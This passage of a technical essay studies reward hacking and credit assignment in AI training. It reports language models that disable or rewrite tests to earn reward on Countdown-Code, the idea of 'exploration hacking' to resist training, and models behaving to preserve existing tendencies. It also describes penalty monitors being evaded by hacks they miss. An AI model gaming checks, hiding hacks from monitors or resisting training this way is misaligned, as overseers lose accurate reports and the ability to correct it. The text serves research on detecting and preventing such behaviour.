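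The toy model's relevance to real networks is also uncertain. DaemonicSigil built the strengthening effect into the function and conceded that the model was contrived and revealed little about how common such traps are. A search is usually less likely to get stuck in a local minimum when there are many dimensions, and modern networks have billions of weights. Another commenter reran the model with 1,000 dimensions for 10,000 steps, and the search still seemed to be heading for a minimum. However, the commenter wasn't sure that the settings suited the larger model. The toy model also contains no circuits, so a trapped search isn't evidence that a circuit can protect its own objective.

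### Genes that spread at the organism's expense

Meiotic drive is a well-documented biological case of a part that benefits by harming the whole. An animal usually has two copies of each gene and passes one of them, chosen at random, to each offspring. In meiotic drive, one copy gets into more than half of the offspring. The t haplotype, a group of linked genes in house mice, does this by damaging sperm that don't carry it. Males with one copy often pass it to 90 percent or more of their offspring instead of the usual 50 percent.

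This advantage can outweigh a substantial drop in the number of offspring that carriers have. Females pass the t haplotype on at the normal rate of 50 percent, so the average for both sexes is 70 percent. While the haplotype is rare, its copies therefore multiply by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, in each generation. If carriers had 20 percent fewer offspring than other mice, its copies would still multiply by 1.12, enough to go from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100 in 20 generations. The haplotype doesn't spread to every mouse, partly because many versions kill embryos that inherit two copies, and males that survive with two copies are sterile.

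This closely parallels internal reward capture if we treat copies as credit and the animal's reproduction as R, because the haplotype gains credit while lowering R. Wentworth gives a more extreme example, in which a gene causes its carriers to have more sons until the species dies out. The gene may be on the Y chromosome, which only sons inherit, so a father whose offspring are all sons passes on twice as many copies of it, even as the population runs out of females. This answers a commenter's objection that a shortage of females should favour genes for daughters.

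The comparison with neural networks fails because credit works differently in them. Two versions of a gene compete for the same place in the offspring, so one can gain by destroying sperm that carry the other. A weight in a network already has its own place, makes no copies of itself and gains nothing directly from a rival's removal. The t haplotype's success also depends only partly on how well the animal reproduces, so it can spread even if it reduces that reproduction by 20 percent. Gradient descent, in contrast, lowers a weight if increasing it would raise the loss even slightly.

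Meiotic drive is therefore a better analogy for systems that copy their parts or make them compete for a limited supply, such as classifier systems and, more loosely, mixture-of-experts networks.

Sexual reproduction gives animals another defence, which ordinary gradient descent lacks. It keeps shuffling genes into new combinations, so a gene that harms the animal isn't reliably inherited with the same other genes in each generation. The t haplotype partly escapes this because a rearrangement of the chromosome keeps its genes together. The weights in a network stay together throughout training. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, is a loose counterpart to shuffling because it prevents units from depending too heavily on particular other units. But even without shuffling, staying together doesn't protect a group of weights that raises the loss, because gradient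 descent adjusts all of them.

### When behaviour changes the training data

Most of these objections don't apply to behavioural gradient hacking. Conjecture explicitly limits its argument to training on examples that the model can't influence. But in reinforcement learning, the model's actions help determine what it experiences next. Developers may also choose new training examples based on the model's earlier answers.

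The earlier formula shows the effect if p is the probability of an action. The policy gradient's expected change is p(1 − p) times the difference in average reward. If the action would raise the reward by 1, the expected change is 0.09 per run when the model tries it one time in ten, and about 0.001 when the model tries it one time in a thousand, so learning is about 90 times slower. The credit is correct on every run, but the model rarely produces the experience that would change its behaviour.

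Ngo calls doing this deliberately "exploration hacking." The same slow learning can happen by accident if a habit drifts to a high probability before the model has tried the better action often enough, so a low rate of exploration does not by itself show that a model is resisting training. Researchers have found that some language models, when they have information about how training would change them, behave during training in ways that can help preserve their existing tendencies.

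More accurate credit assignment wouldn't solve this problem, because it can't supply the missing experience. Developers would have to change what the model learns from, for example by adding demonstrations of actions it rarely tries. They would also need a score that correctly rewards those actions, since extra exploration under a faulty score could help the model find a loophole.

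## Can redirecting credit inside a network stop the whole agent from gaming its reward?

Redirecting credit can sometimes stop the whole agent from gaming its reward, but only with outside information about which behaviour counts as gaming. Gradient routing sends the updates from detected hacks into parameters that engineers later delete, and in some experiments this removed almost all reward hacking. Gradient fingerprints help engineers find hacks and leave them out of training. Inoculation prompting and preventive steering reduce what a network learns from bad examples. These methods act on the network's updates, but an agent can game its reward even when credit is assigned correctly inside the network. Most of them leave the faulty reward unchanged.

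### A model that rewrote its own test

In the number puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. If the numbers are 44, 19 and 35 and the target is 98, the answer is 44 + 19 + 35. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) turned this puzzle into a programming task that language models could either solve or cheat on.

The model receives a puzzle file with a blank for the answer and a second file with a test that checks the answer. It returns edited versions of both. R is 1 if the returned test passes and 0 otherwise. To measure V, the researchers checked each answer against the original puzzle, but they did not use this result in training. A model can earn R without V by making the test always pass or by changing the target to a number it can easily reach.

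The models first learned to imitate solutions by o4-mini, an OpenAI model. The researchers kept only the solutions that passed the test, a common way to filter such data, but about 1.2 percent of the 15,599 they kept had passed by cheating. The models then practised on 4,000 new puzzles with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several answers to the same question.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct didn't learn to cheat when it went straight to reinforcement learning. When an imitation stage came first, it did learn to, and it cheated on 96.3 percent of puzzles when it always chose the most likely next token and on 85.0 percent when it sampled tokens according to their probabilities. Nearly all of these cheats disabled the test. As R rose, the share of puzzles the model really solved fell sharply.

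Not every model behaved this way. Two of the eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, while Llama3.1-8B almost never cheated even after imitating the same solutions. In models that did learn to cheat, the cheating could spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing answers that involved cheating rose from 3 to 38 percent.

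### The hack earned its credit

Suppose the model writes eight answers to one puzzle. One solves it, two disable the test and five fail. The average reward is 3/8, so GRPO gives the honest answer and each hack an advantage of 0.625, and each failure an advantage of −0.375. If the researchers had used V as the reward, the honest answer would have had an advantage of 0.875, and the hacks −0.125, the same as the failures.

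GRPO therefore strengthens whatever parameters made the hacks more likely. This follows from the update rule, though Khalifa and colleagues measured answers and rewards, not individual parameters. The credit is also correct, because the hacks do raise the reward. If the model would solve 60 percent of puzzles without its habit of disabling the test, and passes every test with it, the habit adds 0.4 to the average reward. GRPO may also have strengthened irrelevant remarks in the same answers, but that error isn't needed to explain why the hack spread.

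A policy gradient is slow to strengthen an action that the model rarely tries. Imitating a few hacks can make the model try them often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen them, which helps to explain why so few bad examples mattered.

As with the rover's image-sharpening program, assigning credit more exactly would not have helped. To change the outcome, engineers need a way to treat a rewarded hack differently from a rewarded solution.

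### Gradient routing

Gradient routing does this by controlling which parameters learn from which examples. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it to the Countdown task using a different model, Qwen3-8B. They froze the original network and added two adapters, which are small sets of new units in every layer. The "retain" adapter is meant to hold useful skills, and the "forget" adapter is meant to hold hacks. Together the adapters add about 0.7 percent to the network's parameters.

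A monitor, which can be a simple program or another language model, flags answers that it identifies as hacks. The network also practises in an "anchor" environment, a separate set of tasks where hacking is impossible. The updates then depend on where an answer came from:

| Answer | Adapters in use | Update to the retain adapter | Update to the forget adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | Both | None | Doubled |
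| Not flagged | Both | Normal | Normal |
| From the anchor environment | Retain only | Normal | None |

After training, the engineers delete the forget adapter.

In the Countdown experiment, the monitor never changes an answer's reward. A flagged hack still earns 1, and the doubled update makes up for the missing update to the retain adapter. Without the doubling, training would push less strongly towards detected hacks than towards undetected ones, so the monitor would indirectly become part of the reward.

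Ward and colleagues also had to change how GRPO calculates the average reward. Suppose four of eight answers are flagged hacks with a reward of 1, one is an honest solution with a reward of 1, and three are failures with a reward of 0. The ordinary average is 0.625, so the honest answer gets an advantage of 0.375 and each failure gets −0.625. The four answers that update the retain adapter then have a total advantage of −1.5, which mostly pushes that adapter away from its current behavior. If the average leaves out the flagged hacks, it falls to 0.25. The honest answer then gets 0.75, each failure gets −0.25, and the total is zero.

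### What routing achieved

Ward and colleagues deliberately made the monitor incomplete. It caught every answer that replaced the test with one that always passes, but missed other hacks, such as removing the check that each number appears only once.

They first used the monitor as a penalty on the reward. This closed one gap between R and V, but the model learned to exploit another. It stopped replacing the test and instead removed the check in about 26 percent of its answers. A developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacks.

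With routing, the complete network still replaced the test in up to 38 percent of its answers. After the researchers deleted the forget adapter, the rate for all kinds of hack fell to 1.6 percent, below the 4.7 percent before reinforcement learning. The network kept much of what it had learned. Ward and colleagues report that it improved by roughly 16 percentage points on puzzles where cheating was impossible, although one of their tables shows a larger gain in task performance, from 60.2 to 79.2 percent.

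Some of the benefit could have come simply from deleting half of the new parameters. To test this, the researchers updated both adapters on every answer and then deleted one. The remaining network solved puzzles equally well but hacked in about 22 percent of its answers, so the routing made a large difference.

Ward and colleagues also trained a much smaller model, with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks. In one, the model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned 1 point for the right answer. On colour questions, it also earned 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor caught all of these words except "indeed". When trained with a penalty for flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" every time. Routing avoided this and had the lowest hacking rates of the methods tested across the six tasks. But this is a less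 pure test of routing, because the researchers used the same tasks as anchors and penalised flagged answers there, so the monitor did change the reward for a fifth of the training answers.

A third experiment used imitation instead of reinforcement learning. Qwen3-32B learned from recorded solutions to programming tasks. Half of the solutions were hacks, and the monitor flagged only a fifth of those. The researchers then told the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The model trained with routing never cheated, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 percent. Without the instruction to cheat, most methods kept hacking below about 5 percent, so routing had little room to do better. Each method had only one training run. Ward and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat is disobeying its user, which isn't always desirable.

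### What happens to hacks that the monitor misses

Undetected hacks update both adapters, so the retain adapter could learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons it may learn less than expected.

The simplest explanation is that the complete network already has a hack that earns full reward. Another kind of hack would earn no more, so the network rarely produces it, and neither adapter gets much chance to learn it. This happened in the Countdown experiment, where the kinds of hack the monitor missed never became common.

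The other two reasons concern the updates. Suppose a hack requires an internal signal of 10, and the forget adapter has already learned from detected hacks to supply 8. An undetected hack that uses the same signal then leaves an error of only 2. If one unit in each adapter is equally active, and only their outgoing weights change, each adapter learns to supply 1 of the remaining 2. Without the forget adapter, the retain adapter would have had to supply all 10. Ward and colleagues call this reduction in the update "inoculation".

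The forget adapter may also take a larger share of what remains, which researchers call absorption. If its unit is three times as active as the retain adapter's unit, its outgoing weight gets three times the update, and any given change in that weight has three times the effect on the output. The forget adapter therefore contributes nine times as much as the retain adapter, supplying 1.8 of the missing 2 while the retain adapter supplies 0.2. Deleting the forget adapter then removes almost the whole signal, even though the monitor never flagged these hacks.

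The figures are invented. The evidence for absorption is weak. Ward and colleagues didn't find the strong separation between the two adapters' gradients that earlier researchers had reported. But in the imitation experiment, routing worked better than a fixed adapter that had already learned the hacks, so inoculation by a fixed adapter is probably not the whole explanation.

*Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, an online post about small-budget experiments, describes an attempt to produce absorption without a monitor. The author used pairs of honest and cheating solutions to set the adapters' starting weights, so that one adapter began with a bias towards hacking. Deleting that adapter after training reduced the hacking rate from 52.9 to 19.5 percent. But when the author swapped the two starting biases, the rate after deletion was still only about 22 percent. Much of the reduction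 may therefore have come from deleting either half of the trained parameters.

The same post shows how easily these experiments can mislead. An early version sorted answers using a direction in the network's activity that was supposed to represent hacking, and hacking fell to zero. A direction for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well. The hacks had come from another model while the honest answers had not, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them. With this problem fixed, none of these directions identified hacks accurately enough to use for routing.

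### When routing fails

Routing can't teach a network a skill it never uses during training. In one of the six small tasks, the model had to sort a list of numbers but sometimes earned extra reward for copying the list unchanged. Ward and colleagues made a harder version by removing the clearest sign of when copying would earn extra reward. The model then copied every list, so there were no sorted lists to reinforce. A penalty worked slightly better here because it changed which answers were worth trying.

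Honest answers update both adapters, so deleting the forget adapter can also remove some of the useful skills the network learned from them. Routing often led to worse performance on the intended task than a penalty did.

Hacking can survive if the detected and undetected hacks have too little in common. In an addition task, swapping the words the monitor caught with those it missed left the final model hacking about 60 percent of the time. But routing often still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor caught only a tenth of the hacks it could recognise. False alarms are another concern, because routing would send honest answers to the adapter that engineers later delete. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* notes that two earlier papers on routing tested the effect of missing labels but not of false alarms.

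### Finding hacks by the updates they produce

A monitor that reads a model's answers can miss a hack that looks like honest work. For example, a model may find the answer hidden in the question and then write a convincing explanation for it. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look instead at the update that each answer would produce:

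1. They choose the five layers that change the network's internal activity the most and add small adapters to them.
2. For each answer, they calculate the gradient that would make the network more likely to write that answer.
3. They compress the gradient with a random projection and scale it to a length of 1. The result is the answer's fingerprint.
4. A standard clustering algorithm divides the fingerprints into two groups.
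5. An expert reads the 16 answers nearest the centre of each group and decides which group consists of hacks. In the experiments, a strong language model played the expert.

Policy gradient methods in reinforcement learning multiply this same kind of gradient by the reward or advantage, so two answers with equal rewards can still change the network in different directions. The fingerprint keeps only the gradient's direction, not its size.

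Each answer gets a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a hack:

score = e^(−a) / (e^(−a) + e^(−b))

where a is the squared distance from the fingerprint to the centre of the hacking group, and b is the squared distance to the centre of the other group. If a is 0.4 and b is 1.2, the score is 0.69.

The researchers tested the method on mathematics, programming and multiple-choice logic problems. In the first two, they hid the correct answer in the prompt, for instance by presenting it as the problem number. They counted a correct response as a hack if the model failed the same problem when the hidden answer was wrong. In the logic problems, a model could guess the answer, so they asked GPT-5 to judge whether the reasoning supported it.

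Fingerprints detected hacks more accurately than either a language model that read the reasoning or TRACE, which cuts the reasoning short to see how early the trained model can give the rewarded answer. The accuracy measure was F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the hacks and raises few false alarms. On the logic problems, fingerprints scored around 80 percent, TRACE about 60 and the language model about 40. On programming, the scores were around 80, 60 and 10. Early in the mathematics training, fingerprints already detected hacks reliably, while TRACE reached at most 53 percent and the language model 43.

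The comparison slightly favours fingerprints, because they had 32 labelled examples and the other two methods had none. Fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90 percent of the answers were hacks. The clustering algorithm tends to form groups of similar size, so it may then split the hacks between both groups. The method is therefore most useful before hacks become that common.

### Training on the answers that remain

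Wang and colleagues next used the fingerprints to filter training data. They stopped reinforcement learning partway, collected answers that had earned the reward, removed the suspected hacks and trained the model to imitate the rest.

| Training | Mathematics (% truly correct) | Programming (% truly correct) | Logic (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partway checkpoint | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Reinforcement learning with the loophole, no filter | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
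| Imitation of randomly chosen answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Imitation of answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Imitation of answers chosen by fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | Not applicable |

The fingerprint filter gave the best result of the three on every task, but the model trained with it still performed well below one trained without the loophole. In mathematics, 88 percent of the answers that passed the fingerprint filter were honest, compared with 71 percent for TRACE, so some hacks still got into the training data.

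Unlike routing, filtering changes what counts as success, because the model no longer learns from detected hacks. The researchers filtered the answers once, after reinforcement learning ended. If developers used the fingerprint score as a reward during reinforcement learning, the model might learn hacks with honest-looking fingerprints, much as the Countdown model learned hacks that its monitor missed.

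### Supplying the bad behaviour during training

Two other methods reduce what a network learns from bad examples by adding something that encourages the bad behaviour during training, then removing it afterwards. In inoculation prompting, the addition is an instruction, such as telling the model to make the test pass by any means. In preventive steering, it is a fixed pattern of internal activity, which researchers find by comparing the network's activity on good and bad examples:

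activity during training = normal activity + strength × bad-behaviour pattern

A small example shows why this might work. Suppose the training examples would push the network's signal for some trait from 0 to 10. If the added pattern supplies 4, the network only has to learn the other 6. If it supplies 12, the examples push the network's own signal down to −2, and the signal stays there after the researchers remove the pattern.

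*Shifting the Gradient* tested both methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using examples of an "evil" character, such as advice on how to manipulate people. The model had no reward to game, so the results show how the methods affect learning from bad examples, not whether they prevent reward hacking. The researchers measured how closely the gradient lined up with the evil trait. A positive value means training strengthens the trait.

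| | No defence | Preventive steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of the update with the trait, before training | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Trait score after full training (0 to 100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Prediction error on the evil examples, before training | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |

Steering reversed the push towards the trait, while inoculation prompting reduced it almost to zero. The prompt also made the evil examples easier to predict, which fits the idea that it "explains away" the bad behaviour and leaves less to learn. Steering made them harder to predict at the strength used, so it can't work only by explaining the behaviour away.

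The two methods differed more when the researchers first made the model evil and then continued training it on evil examples. Steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points compared with undefended training, while inoculation prompting lowered it by only 0.7. The inoculation runs rotated among three prompts. A single fixed prompt worked somewhat better, but still much less well than steering.

The same researchers had forced the gradient towards or away from the trait and found that its direction matters. In a shorter run, they also removed the gradient's component along the trait direction while each defence was in use. With steering, the trait score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, so the defence was weaker but still had some effect. With inoculation prompting, the score barely changed, from 1.2 to 1.1. The shift along this direction therefore explains part of how steering works, but inoculation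 prompting doesn't depend on it.

The researchers draw only limited conclusions from these interventions. Forcing the gradient to strengthen the trait made the model much less coherent, and forcing it in either direction for longer made the model's language break down. Most of the detailed analysis covers one trait in one model. Across other traits and models, a larger shift in the gradient didn't reliably lead to a better defence. For hallucination, steering shifted the gradient strongly but only reduced the trait score from 99.3 to 86.0.

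Both defences can also block harmless learning. When the evil examples were written entirely in capital letters, an undefended model learned to use capitals almost all the time. At the strengths in the table, the defended models used them only about half the time.

Tests on the Countdown task give more direct evidence about reward hacking. Khalifa and colleagues found that inoculation prompting nearly eliminated hacking once they removed the prompt, but true success fell early in training and only partly recovered. Ward and colleagues found that inoculation prompting and preventive steering reduced hacking without eliminating it, and that both performed worse than routing. In a version where only half of the puzzles allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did as well as routing. This may be because the model could still learn from the puzzles that didn't allow cheating, even while the prompt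 encouraged it to cheat on the others.

### Repairing the objective or moving its faults

Gradient routing leaves R unchanged but controls where the network stores the behaviour that R wrongly rewards. The complete network still games its reward, and engineers then remove the part responsible for most of the gaming. If they kept training the remaining network on R without routing, disabling the test would still earn a reward of 1, so the network would probably learn to do it again. Inoculation prompting and preventive steering also leave the fault in R, but they tie some of the bad behaviour to a prompt or a pattern of activity instead of a set of parameters.

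Other methods used on the Countdown task do change the objective. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward for detected hacks, which brought hacking below 20 percent while true success continued to improve. In their setup, any change to the puzzle or the test revealed a hack, so a simple file comparison could catch every one. They got their best result by removing the hacks before the imitation stage. Hacking then stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78 percent of the puzzles.

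*Right in the Right Way* (2026) added a reward learned from demonstrations, 10 percent of which were hacks. The model hacked very little and solved almost as many puzzles as one trained directly on the true reward. The paper warns that this won't always prevent hacking, because the learned reward depends on demonstrations that contain good behaviour.

Repairing the reward is better than routing when the repair is accurate, because training then stops favouring the hack. With a poor monitor, a penalty can replace a visible hack with a hidden one, as it did for Ward and colleagues. Routing has an advantage here because the model gains nothing by avoiding the monitor. But routing still needs the monitor to catch enough hacks of the right kind, since R alone gives a disabled test and a solved puzzle the same score.

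## How can one tell which of the two failures has occurred?

A part has probably captured credit if its credit keeps growing even though removing it doesn't reduce the system's reward. The system is gaming its specification if its reward rises but an independent check shows that the intended result hasn't improved. Removal tests need care in neural networks, because other parts can compensate for a missing one. H59 can also be described as an agent that gamed its own score, but the repair would be the same.

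### Three measurements

The warning sign of internal reward capture is a part whose credit keeps rising while its contribution stays flat. A single reading of credit is of little use, because credit and reward usually have different units. A classifier system already records credit as strength, and a market records it as wealth. In a mixture-of-experts network, the nearest equivalent is the router's average probability for an expert. An ordinary network keeps no such record, so researchers have to save copies during training and compare the weights that connect the part to the rest of the network. Repeating the training from other random starting points helps to rule out luck, because only a faulty credit rule will keep favouring the same kind of part.

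Testers can measure a part's contribution by comparing the reward, R, with and without the part. They should average the difference over enough runs to distinguish it from the normal variation in R.

One can check the intended result, V, in a way that training never used. A small sample can be enough, because if 5 percent of a model's answers are hacks, inspecting 60 random answers gives a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Making the check independent is harder. Zhang warns that a verifier from the same family of language models as the system it grades can drift along with that system until its scores are no longer informative. One of the few remedies in the survey ties the critic to a program that checks formal proofs.

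| Credit | R without the part | V | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Falls | Rises with R | Neither failure |
| High or rising | Stays the same | Rises with R | Internal reward capture, unless the part is a spare |
| High | Falls | Doesn't rise with R | Specification gaming |
| High or rising | Stays the same | Doesn't rise with R | Both failures, with other parts doing the gaming |
| Low | Falls | Rises with R | Too little credit, the reverse of capture |

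Measuring V as well as R, with and without a part, can show which part is responsible for gaming. Removing the rover's image-sharpening program lowers R by 40 and leaves V unchanged, while removing the lens cleaner lowers both by 30.

A removal test on a finished system can miss damage that happened during learning. In the classifier example, the idle rule P halved rule A's bid to 50, so A lost to a rule that led to a less valuable door. Removing P afterwards changes nothing, because A still bids 50 and never gets a chance to earn more. This shows that P's credit is unearned, but only retraining without P can reveal the damage. If the system tried both doors often enough during retraining, A would come to bid 100 and win.

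### Removal tests in neural networks

Ablation means removing a part from a neural network. Researchers replace the part's output with something uninformative and run the network again without further training. The replacement may be zero, the part's average output, or its output on an unrelated input.

The choice of replacement value can affect the result. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that setting a part's output to zero sometimes raised the score of the correct next word, even though the part had been supporting that word. The choice seems to matter less for large groups of parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared zero and average replacement on circuits, which are groups of parts that produce a behaviour together. The accuracy losses from the two methods had correlations between 0.90 and 0.97.

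Redundancy and teamwork cause larger errors. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes them with logic gates. In an AND gate the result needs every part, and in an OR gate any one part is enough. Removing parts from a working network finds all the members of an AND gate but can miss members of an OR gate. Restoring parts to a disrupted network has the opposite strengths. The bicycle workshop shows why:

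| | Lost if one mechanic leaves | Gained if only that mechanic works |
|---|---|---|
| Ana or Ben, on a cargo bike that takes two people to lift | 10 euros | 0 |
| Ana or Ben, on a puncture that either could fix | 0 | 10 euros |
| Cem, who does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The two tests together distinguish Cem from a mechanic who is just a spare, but they can't show how to split the pay for the cargo bike. Even if the owner paid Ana 9 euros and Ben 1, neither would get more than their contribution.

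Some spares appear useless in both tests. Removing one of the rover team's two cameras doesn't reduce the team's performance, and restoring one camera alone doesn't improve it because there is no lamp. That camera gives the same results as the idle rover until the tester removes the other camera and repeats the removal test.

### When other parts compensate

In a neural network, a later part may also change its behaviour when an earlier one is removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). They gave it 1,209 prompts that tested factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

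The researchers compared two measures of a layer's importance. Its direct effect is how much its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. Its total effect is how far that score falls when the layer is removed and later layers can respond. They expected the total effect to be at least as large, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it, but for most layers and prompts it was smaller.

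When McGrath and colleagues removed an attention layer (a layer that moves information between words), another attention layer often contributed more. Some late layers of a different type, which normally lower the score of the preferred word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the loss, so a layer that directly added 10 points would seem to add only about 3. They warn against concluding that a part is unimportant just because removing it has little effect.

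Such a layer's contribution really is small, but its credit is earned because it did the work in the intact network. That makes it more like the spare camera than like Cem.

Rushing and Nanda later tested single attention heads, the components of an attention layer, on ordinary text. Compensation occurred in several families of models, but it was partial and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. They attribute possibly 30 percent of the compensation to normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. For example, if one head supplies 0.5 of a word's score of 20, and removing it makes normalisation amplify the rest by 2 percent, the remaining 19.5 becomes 19.89. The head then seems to contribute only 0.11, although no other part has taken over its work.

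Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example of how much a removal test can miss. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads do most of the copying of "Mary" to the output. Removing all three changed the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing the backups too did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

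Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in measurements of each part of the intact network. They therefore remove the main parts and test whether removing each remaining part now has a larger effect than before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40. The tester therefore has to know which main parts to remove.

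Testing a larger group of parts doesn't always produce a larger effect. On the same task, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) found that replacing the outputs of all 144 attention heads did less damage than replacing those of the 26 heads in the known circuit. Effects measured one part at a time can't predict this, because the parts also interact in pairs and larger groups.

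Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect. Instead of simply removing these neurons' signal, they varied it by degrees and measured how much later parts contributed to the right verdict. A backup that switches on should stay flat and then jump. For 68 of 81 later parts, the contribution instead followed a roughly straight line:

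contribution = own effect + γ × strength of the main signal

The signal's strength is 1 in the normal network and 0 after its removal. Suppose a part's own effect is 1 and γ is −3. The part then contributes 1 − 3 = −2 in the normal network and +1 after the removal. It was opposing the main signal all along, although its positive contribution after the removal makes it look like a backup. Ahmad and colleagues call such parts counterweights, and 52 of the 68 were of this kind.

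The evidence covers a narrow range of tasks, and the researchers chose the 81 parts because they affected words connected with truth or falsehood. But their account also fits seven of the ten heads they could test in the GPT-2 circuit where Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups. If the account is right, a counterweight is easy to misdiagnose, because removing it from the normal network improves the verdict and makes its credit look unearned. The counterweight might still lower the training loss, for example by making the model less overconfident when it is wrong. Testers should therefore measure a part's contribution on the training score rather than on a more convenient one.

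### Six cases and their remedies

The table applies the three measurements to cases from earlier sections. In the gaming cases, the part is the habit or decision that raises the reward. In most of these cases, nobody has made all three measurements, so some entries follow from how the system works or from the earlier invented figures.

| Part | Credit | R without it | V | Failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
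| Eurisko's H59 | Worth rose to 999 | Unchanged, because the program makes the same discoveries | Unaffected | Capture | Protect the credit records |
| Classifier rule P | Strength rises to 500 | Unchanged at 100 | The door still opens | Capture | Correct the credit rule so that B pays only for messages it needs |
| The boat's habit of circling | Positive | Falls from 120 to 90 | The race stays unfinished | Gaming | Correct the objective to reward progress along the course |
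| A lazy sub-agent | The full team reward | Unchanged at 1 | The answer is still right | Capture | Correct the credit rule to pay by contribution |
| A decision to start idle sub-agents | An extra 0.3 | Falls from 1.3 to 1 | Unchanged at 1 | Gaming | Correct the objective by removing or phasing out the bonus |
| A habit of disabling the test | Rises during training | Falls | Puzzles stay unsolved | Gaming | Correct the objective by checking answers against the original puzzle |

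The remedy for one failure wouldn't fix the other, but a lock can be used against either. Lenat stopped H59 by locking code inside Eurisko, which protected the way the program assigned credit. A developer could stop the last hack by making the test file read-only, which would protect R itself.

For a sub-agent, the removal test means running the task again without it. Zhang points out that a successful run can't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without starting a sub-agent, because that alternative wasn't tried. Assigning credit to a decision not to start one is even harder, since there is no work to examine. Zhang's survey found no method for doing so.

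### Is H59 an agent gaming its own score?

One objection is that the diagnosis depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent is the whole of Eurisko, H59 is a part that captured credit. But we could also treat H59 as an agent with Worth as its score, which it raised without making discoveries.

This view has support in the literature. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, counts H59 as wireheading, which means triggering a reward signal directly instead of doing the work it is meant to reward. He calls it "a more localised case" than another fault in Eurisko, in which the program changed its own standards so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries, and then did nothing for the rest of the night. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post introducing a list of such cases, includes evolutionary algorithms that game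 their fitness function. A rule's worth resembled fitness because it helped to decide which rules ran and which survived. The list itself has an entry for H59.

The best argument for the objection is more general: we can treat any part's credit as its reward, and its contribution as what the designers want from it. Internal reward capture then means that the part's reward rises without the intended result, which is the definition of specification gaming. On this view, every case of capture is specification gaming by a part rather than by the whole system.

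The external reward fixes the boundary, because the agent is whatever receives that reward from outside, and anything the system calculates from it is credit. In the same way, the owner's bonus goes to the workshop, and the workshop's own rule then decides what Cem gets. This matters in practice because testers can detect capture by comparing credit with R, without knowing what the designers want, whereas detecting gaming always requires separate information about V. Calling H59 an agent doesn't remove this difference. The repair would still be to protect the credit records, because there was nothing wrong with the goal of making valuable discoveries.

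The reply is stronger for P than for H59 because P's environment gives a definite reward, whereas Eurisko itself calculated the combined worth that stands in for R when it explored mathematics. The boundary is clearer in the Traveller game, where the results of battles and tournaments could serve as R.

The objection also fits P better than H59. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) describes reward hacking as exploiting a reward function that measures what it was designed to measure but reflects the real goal poorly. Holland's payment rule worked as written when it paid P. Worth, however, was supposed to reflect a rule's usefulness, and H59's false entries prevented this. So even if we treat H59 as an agent, its behaviour is closer to tampering with a score than to exploiting a loophole in one.

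### A sub-agent that trains separately

A sub-agent with its own training is a harder test, because it can receive an outside reward before it joins a larger system. Suppose developers train a checker to find mistakes in mathematical solutions, and give it a reward of 0.1 for each mistake it reports. It learns to report ten mistakes in every solution, nearly all of them imaginary, and receives a reward of 1 per solution. The outside reward goes directly to the checker, so the checker is the whole system at this stage. This is specification gaming under both the objection and the reply, and the remedy is to reward the checker only for real mistakes.

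The developers then put the checker in a team with a solver that ignores its reports. The team receives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, with or without the checker. If the developers have frozen the checker's weights, it receives no credit from the team, so it captures no reward even though it is useless. If they keep training both agents and give each the full team reward, internal reward capture occurs, because the checker receives 1 for each correct answer while contributing nothing. The remedy is to reward each agent according to its contribution.

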